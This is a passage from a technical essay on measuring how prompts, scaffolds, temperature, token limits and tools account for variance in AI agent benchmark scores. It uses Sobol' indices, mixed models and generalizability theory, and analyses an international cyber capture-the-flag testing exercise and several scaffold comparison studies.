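Evaluators can also treat the seed as an input. If they could record and reuse every random number in a run, the same settings and seed would always give the same score, and the ordinary theory would apply again. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity for Discrete Fracture Network* credits this idea to Marrel and colleagues (2012). In *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models*, Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2016) hold one seed fixed, vary the settings and calculate the indices, then repeat this with other seeds to get a distribution for each index.

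They do this because averaging over the noise first can hide an input's effect entirely. Their example is an output *μ* + *σW*, where *W* is random noise with a mean of zero. The average output is *μ*, so an analysis of averages gives *σ* an index of zero, although *σ* controls how widely the results scatter. When the noise is held fixed and *σ* varies as much as *μ*, the index for *σ* averages 34% over draws of *W*. Temperature could behave like *σ*, leaving a model's average score unchanged while making any single run less predictable. Subtracting the noise would then give temperature no share, which is correct for average scores but doesn't explain why two laboratories' single runs disagree.

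The method suits simulations better than language models. Hart and colleagues fit an emulator for each seed to save computation, but their biochemical example still took 400 runs for each of 200 seeds. At $163 per evaluation, those 80,000 runs would cost $13 million. According to Potatmitis and colleagues, most providers either offer no control over the seed or do not keep results reproducible when their infrastructure changes. Even with a fixed seed, a new prompt would apply the same random numbers to different choices of words. Evaluators can change the seed by rerunning the test but can seldom keep it fixed, so subtraction is more practical.

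### Models of passes and failures

Both remedies work on whole scores and ignore which tasks the model passed. A mixed-effects model uses the individual results. For configuration *c* and task *i*, with success rate *q*, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{q_{ic}}{1-q_{ic}} = \beta_0 + \text{settings}_c + u_i + v_{ic}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. The settings term contains the effects of the prompt, scaffold and temperature, and their interactions. *uᵢ* represents how easy the task is, and *v*ᵢ𝒸 allows a configuration to suit some tasks better than others. The model treats each attempt as a toss of a weighted coin with success rate *q*. This accounts for chance, so a lucky run need not look like an effect of the settings.

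Run noise depends on how difficulty varies across tasks, and 40 equally difficult tasks are close to the worst case. Suppose a model always passes 12 of the 40 tasks, never passes 20, and has an even chance on the other 8. It still scores 40% on average, but only 8 tasks contribute noise, so the run noise is 12.5 instead of 60. Real agent tasks can look like this. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) found in *HiBayES* that on most tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt.

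*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses models of this type to split the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, gives the example of two sets of reasoning questions on which language models averaged about 83%. The language models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on questions about simple tables than on questions about logical validity, but the table questions varied more in difficulty.

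Even with a mixed model, each task needs repeated attempts in each configuration. With only one attempt, a surprising pass could be luck or a real match between that task and that configuration, and the model cannot directly separate the two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* uses leaderboard data with this limitation and combines both effects into a single residual term.

#### Generalizability theory

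Generalizability theory applies the same decomposition to test scores. It comes from educational measurement, where researchers usually ask whether a pupil would get a similar mark from a different examiner or on a different day. The analyst chooses an object of measurement, such as the pupils, and treats the conditions that could have differed as facets. A first study estimates a variance component for the object, each facet and each interaction. A decision study then predicts how reliable the scores would be with more examiners or more tasks.

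Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated data. Three language models rate 120 pieces of writing using four prompts, five times each. The writing itself accounts for 67.5% of the variance, disagreement between models about which pieces are better for 9.5%, and run-to-run variation for 6.7%. The share of variance that is signal when ranking the pieces, called the generalizability coefficient, is

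$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{w}}{\sigma^2_{w} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{wp}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{wm}}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{wpm}}{n_p n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_p n_m n_r}}$$

where *w* stands for the writing, *p* for the prompt and *m* for the model, and each *n* is the number of prompts, models or runs averaged. One prompt, one model and one run give 0.74. Five runs raise this only to 0.78, because repeats shrink only the last term, but two prompts with two models and one run each give 0.88. An evaluator trying to explain score swings would use the same components differently, since the effects of prompts and scaffolds are then the answer instead of the error.

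Generalizability theory differs from Sobol' analysis mainly in usually treating the tested options as a sample. Sobol' indices describe the listed options with their stated probabilities, so two scaffolds are the whole population. In generalizability theory, they are usually a sample from all the scaffolds that evaluators might reasonably have used. This supports a broader conclusion, but two or three options are too few to estimate the variance precisely. In Kishore's example, the variance between the three models is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats prompts as a sample but temperature as fixed, comparing it to a dose. The same distinction makes sense for elicitation, because evaluators don't need to generalize to a random temperature.

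#### HiBayES

HiBayES is UK AISI's framework for fitting such models in layers, with attempts grouped within tasks, tasks within subject areas, and so on. Luettgau and colleagues built it for expensive evaluations with few repeats and uneven data. Each group's estimate also uses data from the other groups, so the estimate for a subject area with ten results moves towards the overall average, while the estimate for one with thousands barely changes. The software reads logs from Inspect, AISI's tool for running evaluations.

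Unequal numbers of questions can badly distort a pooled average. In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES puts overall performance halfway between the two subjects. For the GAIA data, with ten repeats per task and results bunched at 0% and 100%, Luettgau and colleagues use a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success rate for each task from a shared distribution.

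The framework is Bayesian, so the analyst must state in advance which values are plausible. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, but in the two-subject example the prior for the spread between subjects is tight, with 95% of its probability on a standard deviation below about 0.2 log-odds, or 5 percentage points for scores near 50%. That example had thousands of answers, which easily outweighed the prior. A few dozen expensive agent runs might not outweigh a similar prior on the spread between scaffolds, which would then make the scaffold look less important than it is. Anyone using HiBayES to calculate variance shares should repeat the analysis with a wider prior.

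### Percentages and log-odds

Mixed models usually measure effects in log-odds, while evaluators report percentages, and the two scales can give different variance shares for the same results. Suppose a better prompt and a better scaffold each multiply the odds of success by 11:

| Prompt | Scaffold | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Better | Basic | 1 to 9 | 10% |
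| Basic | Better | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Better | Better | 11 to 9 | 55% |

In log-odds, each improvement adds the same amount whatever the other setting is, so there is no interaction, and the prompt and the scaffold each account for 50% of the variance. In percentage points, the better prompt adds 9 points with the basic scaffold and 45 with the better one. The prompt and the scaffold then each have a main-effect variance of 13.5² = 182.25, and the interaction has a variance of 9² = 81, so the prompt and the scaffold each account for 41% of the total and the interaction for 18%.

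Percentages and log-odds give nearly the same result for scores in the middle of the range. In the eight-score example, where scores run from 27% to 59%, the scaffold's main effect accounts for 74% of the variance in percentages and 75% in log-odds. The two scales differ most near zero. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyses SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark on which every model scored below 10%. Differences between tasks account for 24% of the variance when the statistical model is fitted to the raw passes and failures, and 77% in log-odds.

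Percentages are the better scale for reporting when a safety decision depends on one. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 05* (2026) recommends reporting statistics on the scale used to make decisions, because a nonlinear change of scale can lead to markedly different interpretations. Evaluators can still fit the model in log-odds, which handles scores near zero better. They can then use it to predict the success rate for every task in every configuration, average over the tasks, and calculate Sobol' indices from those averages. They have to convert log-odds to percentages before averaging, because converting the average of several log-odds does not give the average score.

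### Fixed tasks and sampled tasks

Keller and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the 40 tasks are fixed, the score of the model with 12 certain passes, 20 certain failures and 8 even chances varies only because of run noise. The variance is 12.5, so the standard error is 3.5 points. If the tasks are a random sample of possible tasks, another sample might contain more easy ones. This adds 47.5 to the variance, for a total of 60 and a standard error of 7.7 points. Ten runs per task would cut the standard error to 1.1 points for fixed tasks but only to 7.0 for sampled tasks.

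Comparisons between configurations suffer less from this, provided every configuration faces the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks can raise all the scores together and leave the differences mostly unchanged. But the differences still depend on which tasks are chosen if tasks respond differently to a setting. Suppose the full scaffold raises success by an average of 20 points over all tasks of a certain kind, with a standard deviation of 40 points across tasks. Sets of 40 tasks would then typically show an average gain of between 14 and 26 points. Estimates of the scaffold's variance, which is 100 in the example, would typically range from about 47 to 173, however many times the evaluators repeated each run.

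Treating the tasks as fixed is enough to explain why two laboratories got different scores on the same benchmark. Someone deciding how to elicit a model's full ability to attack real networks needs to treat them as a sample from a wider range of tasks, since a real target won't be one of the 40. That requires enough tasks to estimate how much they differ. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests AI agents in a simulated company, has only eight, so it estimates the average difference between conditions instead of fitting a mixed-effects model, using a method that allows for correlation between results from the same task. A dangerous-capability evaluation with a similarly small set of long tasks could report how the settings affected those tasks, but would have little basis for estimating how the effects vary across others.

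## An international cyber test that varied five settings

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deliberately varied the elicitation settings in a dangerous-capability evaluation, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The UK's AISI led the cyber strand and ran its tests along with the European Union's AI Office and Australia, while teams from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. The Network first released results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), so the models are old by current standards. The aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rank them, and the two openly released models are identified only as Model E and Model F.

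### Ten configurations

Both models attempted two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, the hardest of which took human teams almost 25 hours, according to Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024). Intercode has 79 tasks and is much easier. In the baseline configuration, each model tried every task ten times at a temperature of 0.7, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and two main tools, one for Bash commands and one for Python. After checking that their baselines agreed, the institutes each varied different settings, one at a time.

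| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55, 0.7, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15 |
| Token limit | 2.5 million, 5 million |
| Prompt | Baseline, chain-of-thought reasoning, step-by-step reasoning with one worked example |
| Tools | Both, Python only, Bash only |
| Number of attempts | Up to 10 |

Testing different numbers of attempts required no extra runs, because results for fewer than ten attempts could be taken from the same ten. All the prompt tests, including the ordinary prompt used for comparison, ran at a temperature of 1.0 instead of the baseline temperature. In total, each model made 100 attempts at each task across ten configurations, except that there are no results for Model F on Cybench with 5 million tokens.

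The clearest scores come from the prompt tests:

| Prompt, at temperature 1.0 | E, Cybench | F, Cybench | E, Intercode | F, Intercode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.5% | 8.2% | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 9.0% | not stated | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| Worked example | 10.0% | 7.7% | 62.8% | 50.8% |

Seah and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all the variations with HiBayES, AISI's framework for layered data. The benchmark had the largest effect. Model E tended to beat Model F, though their ranges of plausible values overlapped slightly. Changes to the prompt and the tools had no significant effect. Higher temperatures significantly lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's.

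The benchmark effect is large, at 57 percentage points for Model E and 48 for Model F, but it does not help explain why one model gets different scores on the same tasks. Temperature was the only elicitation setting that stood out.

### Small prompt effects and low scores

The finding that prompts had "no significant effect" is less conclusive than it sounds. On Intercode, the chain-of-thought prompt lowered Model E's score by 5.5 points, and the worked example lowered Model F's by 5.7. Those two configurations had standard deviations of 4.5 and 5.5 points across attempts, so their ten-attempt averages have standard errors of about 1.4 and 1.7 points. If the baseline runs were no noisier, each drop is between two and three times its own standard error. These drops are also the largest differences among several comparisons, so chance probably exaggerates them a little.

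The fitted model could easily have missed such effects, because its only interaction was between language model and temperature. It estimated one effect for each prompt across both language models and both benchmarks. The chain-of-thought prompt lowered Model E's Intercode score by 5.5 points but Model F's by only 0.9, and a shared estimate falls between the two.

The same prompt can have opposite effects on different models. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with the same four prompting strategies on reverse-engineering tasks, in which an agent must work out what a compiled program does. On the harder of the two task sets, a prompt to keep a ledger of facts and hypotheses raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 48.3% to 55.2% but lowered GPT-5.4 from 33.9% to 27.1%, so the average over those two models barely changed.

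The Cybench results could neither confirm nor rule out the drop seen on Intercode because of a floor effect, the loss of information that occurs when nearly every score is close to zero. Model E's drop from 67.5% to 62.0% on Intercode equals 0.24 in log-odds. The same drop from its Cybench score of 10.5% would leave 8.4%, a loss of only about 2 points. Cybench scores had standard deviations of up to 3.1 points between attempts, so the standard error of a difference between two configurations could be as high as 1.4 points. The institutes measured a loss of 1.5 points, which is compatible with both the Intercode effect and no effect.

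Current models no longer have this problem. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports 94.1% for GPT-5.5 on a 39-task version of Cybench. DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has open weights, scored 86.4% with a budget of up to $2.10 per attempt and 76.1% when only successes costing $0.80 or less counted. A budget effect of 10 points would have been easy to detect. But GPT-5.5 has less than 6 points left to gain, so a good prompt could raise its score only slightly. Benkraouda and colleagues saw this limit on their easier task set, which includes 27 Intercode tasks. The four strategies averaged between 85.2% and 88.0%.

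### Conflicting accounts of temperature

Temperature had the clearest effect, but the published accounts of it conflict. According to the fitted model, Model E got worse as temperature rose and Model F did not. The Intercode scores are consistent with this: Model E's average fell by 39.1% of its initial value between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15. But the key findings attribute the decline to Model F and describe Model E as largely unaffected, and UK AISI's web summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats this. The labels have probably been swapped.

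Model E's best temperature is also unclear. According to one passage, it is around 0.85 and 1.0, but according to the next, performance declines above 0.85. The Intercode figures support a large loss at the top of the range, but this evidence isn't enough to choose between 0.7 and 0.85.

Model E ran with top-p at 1, which excludes nothing, and without top-k, a setting that restricts the draw to the *k* most likely tokens. Model F ran with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 64. Seah and colleagues suggest that these limits made Model F less sensitive to temperature, so the difference in sensitivity may not come from the models themselves.

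A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that one next token is right and 100,000 others are wrong, each with a score 15 lower. By the temperature formula, the chance of drawing a wrong token is

$$\frac{100{,}000\,e^{-15/T}}{1 + 100{,}000\,e^{-15/T}}$$

The chance of sampling a wrong token is 0.2% at a temperature of 0.85, 3% at 1.0 and 18% at 1.15. Setting top-k to 64 leaves only 63 wrong tokens to sample from, and the chance is then about 0.01% even at 1.15. An agent that writes thousands of tokens would make many errors without the limit and few with it. Temperature and top-k therefore interact, but the exercise changed top-k only when it changed the model. Running Model E at 1.15 with Model F's limits would have helped to show whether the model or the limits were responsible.

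### Token limits and repeated attempts

Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues also used the same attempts to estimate scores at lower limits, counting only the successes that stayed within each limit. They found that returns diminished before 1 million tokens on both benchmarks.

Model E nevertheless hit the 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its Cybench failures, compared with 19% for Model F, which usually quit before reaching it. Model E mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself. It made the same tool call three or more times in a row in 28.9% of attempts, and in 55.3% its reasoning barely changed from one step to the next. Its high rate of hitting the limit therefore doesn't suggest, as it normally would, that the limit was too low.

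Newer models make better use of large token budgets. AISI found that models released since November 2025 could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, with success rising by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) included 71 capture-the-flag tasks with limits of 50 million tokens and also found that larger budgets improved cyber scores. At large budgets, newer models usually scored higher across the paper's benchmarks and solved harder tasks.

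How much the token limit matters also depends on the tasks. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens, so a higher limit could add almost nothing there. The same was true in the joint exercise, but for the opposite reason.

The number of attempts may have been the most influential of the five settings. On Intercode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks (49%) on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 45 (57%). If each model solved these tasks half the time on average, reporting pass@10 would raise the score by about 25 points for Model E and 28 for Model F, several times the effect of any prompt. The fitted model could not show this because it estimated the success rate of single attempts.

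Seah and colleagues conclude that ten attempts reduced uncertainty little compared with five. They seem to base this on the standard deviation between attempts, which levels off as attempts are added. But the standard error of the average keeps falling and is 29% lower with ten attempts than with five. With a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the standard error falls from 2.0 to 1.4 points, which could determine whether a 5-point prompt effect is detectable.

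### Tools that the agents could replace

The tool tests removed the agent's direct connection to either Bash or Python but left both installed on the system. Agents without the Bash tool ran Bash commands from inside Python scripts, and agents without the Python tool started Python from Bash. Scores fell slightly, with the largest drop for Model E without Bash. This shows that either tool can largely replace the other, but the tests did not measure how well a model would do with neither.

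The prompts also continued to list the missing tool, and agents sometimes tried to call it. So the test measured the combined effect of removing a tool and giving a misleading prompt. An evaluator who also corrected the prompt might see a smaller drop in scores.

Working around the missing Python tool raised token use on Intercode 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, according to Seah and colleagues. These multiples are doubtful. Model E's increase was 604 million tokens, which implies that it normally used about 50 million on the whole benchmark, but the attempts that reached the 2.5-million-token limit must have used well over 100 million by themselves. If the increase was anywhere near as large as reported, a missing tool would lower scores more under a tight token limit, but the exercise never tested the two together.

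### Faults in the test environment

Some failures came from problems with the test itself. A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of environment faults, such as timeouts and unavailable services, in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. On one task, both models failed all ten times, at least partly because the virtual machine could not download a file that was available on the open web. Another task's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search cannot show that a fault caused a failure, and some of these tasks could be solved in other ways, so the percentages are better treated as rough indications than as corrections to the scores.

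Faults of this kind distort the variance shares when they affect some configurations more than others, for example if an agent can avoid a broken service only by using Python. If a random 20% of tasks are instead impossible in every configuration, every score falls to about 80% of its proper value and the variance due to each setting falls to 64%, so the shares stay the same. But the variance from run noise falls only to 80%, which makes real effects harder to detect. Evaluators can look for broken tasks beforehand, and Inspect Evals' *Cybench* includes solution variants for checking that the challenges are solvable.

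### What a crossed design would have added

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes changing one factor at a time as the most popular form of sensitivity analysis in the literature. The joint exercise crossed its settings with models and benchmarks, so it could detect that temperature affected Models E and F differently, but it did not cross the settings with one another. Every prompt test ran at a temperature of 1.0, so the results don't show whether the chain-of-thought prompt would also have hurt Model E at 0.7.

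Removing one item at a time from a well-equipped agent is particularly likely to mislead when two items do the same job. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office-style agents in simulated workspaces, tried two scaffold additions, "skills" and "meta", separately and together. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, skills alone added 47 points and meta alone added 54, but the two together added only 50 (an interaction of −51). An evaluator who started with both and removed one would see the score change by only 3 or 4 points, and might conclude that neither matters. Removing both would lower the score by 50 points. Bash and Python could overlap in the same way in the joint exercise.

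Testing every combination of options in the exercise would take 90 configurations: five temperatures, two token limits, three prompts and three sets of tools. But the institutes had already found almost no benefit from 5 million tokens and could estimate results at lower token limits from existing attempts. Without varying the token limit, 45 configurations remain. Two attempts at each task in each configuration would make 90 attempts per task, fewer than the 100 in the exercise.

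The crossed design would also estimate average effects more precisely, because every attempt provides evidence about every setting. Each prompt would have 30 attempts per task instead of 10. With a standard deviation of 4.5 points between attempts, the standard error of the difference between two prompts would fall from 2.0 points to 1.2. For two temperatures, with 18 attempts each, the standard error would be 1.5 points. Evaluators could estimate run noise from the paired attempts, then calculate main-effect and total-effect indices for temperature, prompt and tools.

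Interactions would remain harder to measure. Each combination of prompt and tools would have ten attempts, so the change in a prompt's effect between two sets of tools would have a standard error of 2.8 points. A change the size of the *ClawsBench* interaction would be obvious, but a 5-point change might not be. The design would also use more tokens, since two-thirds of the attempts would lack a tool, compared with a fifth in the exercise. And it would have helped much less on Cybench, where both models failed about nine in ten attempts with every prompt.

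## How scaffolds and prompts divide the variance in other evaluations

The joint cyber test varied an agent's tools and prompts but did not compare whole scaffolds. Other researchers have compared them, mostly on tests of ordinary skills. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports that the choice of scaffold accounts for 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while Starace found that it could move one model's score by 28 percentage points. These figures can both be right because a share of variance depends on what else varied in the study.

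### Ranking models and ranking systems

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyses 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. Nearly all of them come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and these cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The paper asks whether the models would keep the same order if the tasks and scaffolds were different. The answer is a generalizability coefficient, which for ranking models is

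$$E\rho^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{n_t n_s}}$$

where *m* stands for the model, *t* for the task and *s* for the scaffold, and each *n* is the number of tasks or scaffolds. The residual includes run noise. The scaffold's own variance, *σ²ₛ*, does not appear, since a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves their order unchanged.

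Someone choosing a product may want to rank systems instead, meaning particular pairs of model and scaffold. The scaffold's effect is then part of what the ranking should capture:

$$E\rho^2_{\text{system}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{m} + \sigma^2_{s} + \sigma^2_{ms}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \sigma^2_{s} + \sigma^2_{ms} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mt} + \sigma^2_{st} + \sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{n_t}}$$

Across the nine benchmarks, reliability is between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. Five of the benchmarks show the range:

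| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing bugs) | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

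Adding tasks barely improves the reliability of model rankings, because extra tasks do not average out the interaction between model and scaffold. The largest possible gain is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. On Online-Mind2Web, which has two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 0.153 however many tasks are added. This limit implies that the interaction has about 11 times the variance of the lasting differences between models. At that ratio, evaluators would need about 33 scaffolds to reach a reliability of 0.75, even with unlimited tasks.

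The paper also estimates how similar the order of the models is under two different scaffolds. Agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds; the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577.

None of these coefficients measures how much scores change. If a better scaffold added 20 points to every model's score, the two scaffolds would still produce the same ranking.

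The paper's variance components give a better idea of how much scores move. For one model on one benchmark, changing the scaffold brings in the scaffold's general effect (standard deviation 0.79 log-odds) and its interactions with the benchmark (0.69), the model (0.36) and both together (0.55). These combine to a standard deviation of 1.24, and a change of that size would raise the chance of success on a task from 50% to 78%. The same calculation for a change of model, with the scaffold fixed, gives 1.14, so on these benchmarks the choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the choice among 54 models.

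That comparison is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the scaffold's general effect runs from 0.06 to 1.74, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Scaffolds also seem to change which tasks a model solves more than how many. The interaction between task and scaffold has a standard deviation of 1.03 log-odds, compared with 0.88 for the interaction between task and model, and the paper gives an 84% probability that this difference is real.

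### Controlled comparisons

A leaderboard contains only the combinations of model and scaffold that somebody chose to run. Starace instead planned to test every model with every scaffold, with three attempts at each of 139 GAIA questions. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In another, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plans, acts and reviews progress in three separate roles. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan before it can use any tools.

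On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 for GPT-5.5. On the harder questions, it was 20 points for Haiku, 14 for Opus, 17 for Gemini, 6 for GPT-5.5 and 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Planner-then-executor did not do best on tasks with files to read, contrary to a prediction. However, planner-then-executor with Gemini was the cheapest of all the combinations at both difficulty levels and the most accurate on the harder questions, so a better scaffold need not cost more.

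These gaps count attempts spoiled by the software defect as failures. The defect mostly affected the Claude models in the two structured scaffolds, where Opus completed only about 80% of its attempts on the harder questions. Excluding the spoiled attempts gives Opus's 28-point gap but also cuts the gap on the easier questions from 13 points to 3. The 28-point figure is right only if the spoiled attempts would have succeeded as often as the rest. If the defect mostly affected long attempts at difficult questions, the true gap is smaller.

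The difference in tools may also have mattered, since ReAct had an interactive web browser and the structured scaffolds had a search tool. Excluding the results affected by the defect, ReAct is also the scaffold that did clearly worse for Opus and Sonnet on the harder questions, so the gap might reflect better searching as well as better planning. Haiku provides cleaner evidence that the scaffold itself matters, because its confidence intervals for planner-then-executor and Planner-Actor-Rater did not overlap on the easier questions, although those two scaffolds had identical tools.

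Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran a smaller grid on the retail version of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. They tested three models in all four of the benchmark's scaffolds, running each combination once on the same 15 tasks. The scaffolds differ in ways that a reader of the scores would not notice. For example, the tool-calling scaffold ends an attempt if the model writes a malformed tool call, but ReAct does not.

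| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Few-shot | 73.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Act | 66.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| ReAct | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's score varies by 26.7 points depending on the scaffold, and ReAct is the worst scaffold for every model. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that the scaffold explains only 2.9% of the variance and the model 0.8%. Those are shares of the variance among the 180 individual passes and failures, and most of that variance comes from some tasks being harder than others. In the same data, the scaffold explains 70% of the variance among the 12 scores in the table, the model 19% and their interaction 11%.

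Noise accounts for some of this. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet with the tool-calling scaffold, two of the 15 tasks changed from failure to success, raising the score from 73.3% to 86.7%. That change implies a noise variance of about 44 squared percentage points for each score. Noise of that size would contribute about 11 to the scaffold's variance, which is 70, and about 22 to the interaction's variance, which is only 10. The scaffold effect is therefore probably real, but chance alone could explain why the models' ranking changes between scaffolds. Two changed tasks are weak evidence for the size of the noise, and no single model's difference between its best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant.

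### When answer format looks like a scaffold effect

*Safety Under Scaffolding* has far more data, but it measures safe behaviour rather than capability. Six models answered questions that test for bias, false beliefs, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks) and poor judgement about when to refuse. They answered directly and in three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 usable results. The share of safe answers fell by 0.8 points each with ReAct and a scaffold that adds a critic, but by 7.3 points with a map-reduce scaffold.

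Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call (a "worker"), and combines the workers' answers. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, which left the workers answering open-ended questions. In a check of 150 runs, the options appeared in 75 of the original questions but reached at most five of the workers at any position.

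The study restored the answer options to the workers on 200 questions about bias and false beliefs. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The repair also added an instruction to consider the options, which may have contributed to the recovery. Even so, much of the apparent effect of delegating work came from losing the answer options.

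A separate experiment put 220 matched questions to five models in both formats:

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| False beliefs | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format changes scores by 5 to 20 points on most of these benchmarks, and not always in the same direction. Some of the difference may come from marking, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open-ended ones. Sending the whole question to three workers and combining their answers barely changed scores within either format. The models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers right both with and without the workers.

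The study also found a scaffold effect that was mostly due to a marking error. Two commercial agent frameworks appeared to differ by 48 points on the questions about AI, because the marking program mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer letter and one framework encouraged longer answers. Fixing the program cut the gap to 15 points.

Prompts inside a scaffold can cause a similar confusion. With the number of calls unchanged, replacing neutral instructions with ones that demanded rigorous checks for bias lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. A comparison of whole scaffolds would have attributed these drops to the scaffold. Evaluators who suspect that one component is responsible can vary it separately. A scaffold could also lose the answer options in a multiple-choice test of dangerous biological knowledge, though not in a capture-the-flag task, which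 has none.

In the study's variance decomposition, the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance in outcomes, about 33 times the scaffold's 0.5%. An earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported 19.3% for the benchmark and 0.4% for the scaffold. It also put the reliability of an overall safety score for ranking models at 0.000, while the current estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The change comes largely from corrections to the data, since the current method still gives 0.00 without them. In one of the corrected errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered 2,000 sycophancy questions intended for Gemini 3 Pro. The reliability calculation includes only five models, so neither estimate can establish whether an overall score is reliable.

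### How much prompts matter

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the wording of questions in eight benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They added typos, extra spaces and irrelevant context, and they paraphrased the questions. For each model, they then divided the variance of its right and wrong answers, *Y*, between the questions, *D*, and the prompt variants, *P*:

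$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(E_P[Y \mid D]\big) + E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The last term measures how often the answer to the same question switches between right and wrong as the wording changes. Dividing it by the total variance gives the prompt's total-effect index, with the question as the only other input. This index reaches about half for some models.

Rewording may still move a model's score only a little, because the index includes the interaction between prompt and question. Suppose a model always gets 40 of 100 questions right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right with half of the prompts. If the answers to those 20 questions change independently across prompts, gains and losses mostly cancel, and the score has a standard deviation of only about 2 points. If the same prompts produce right answers to all 20, the score is either 40% or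 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The prompt's share is 20% in both cases, so the index cannot show how much the choice of prompt affects the final score.

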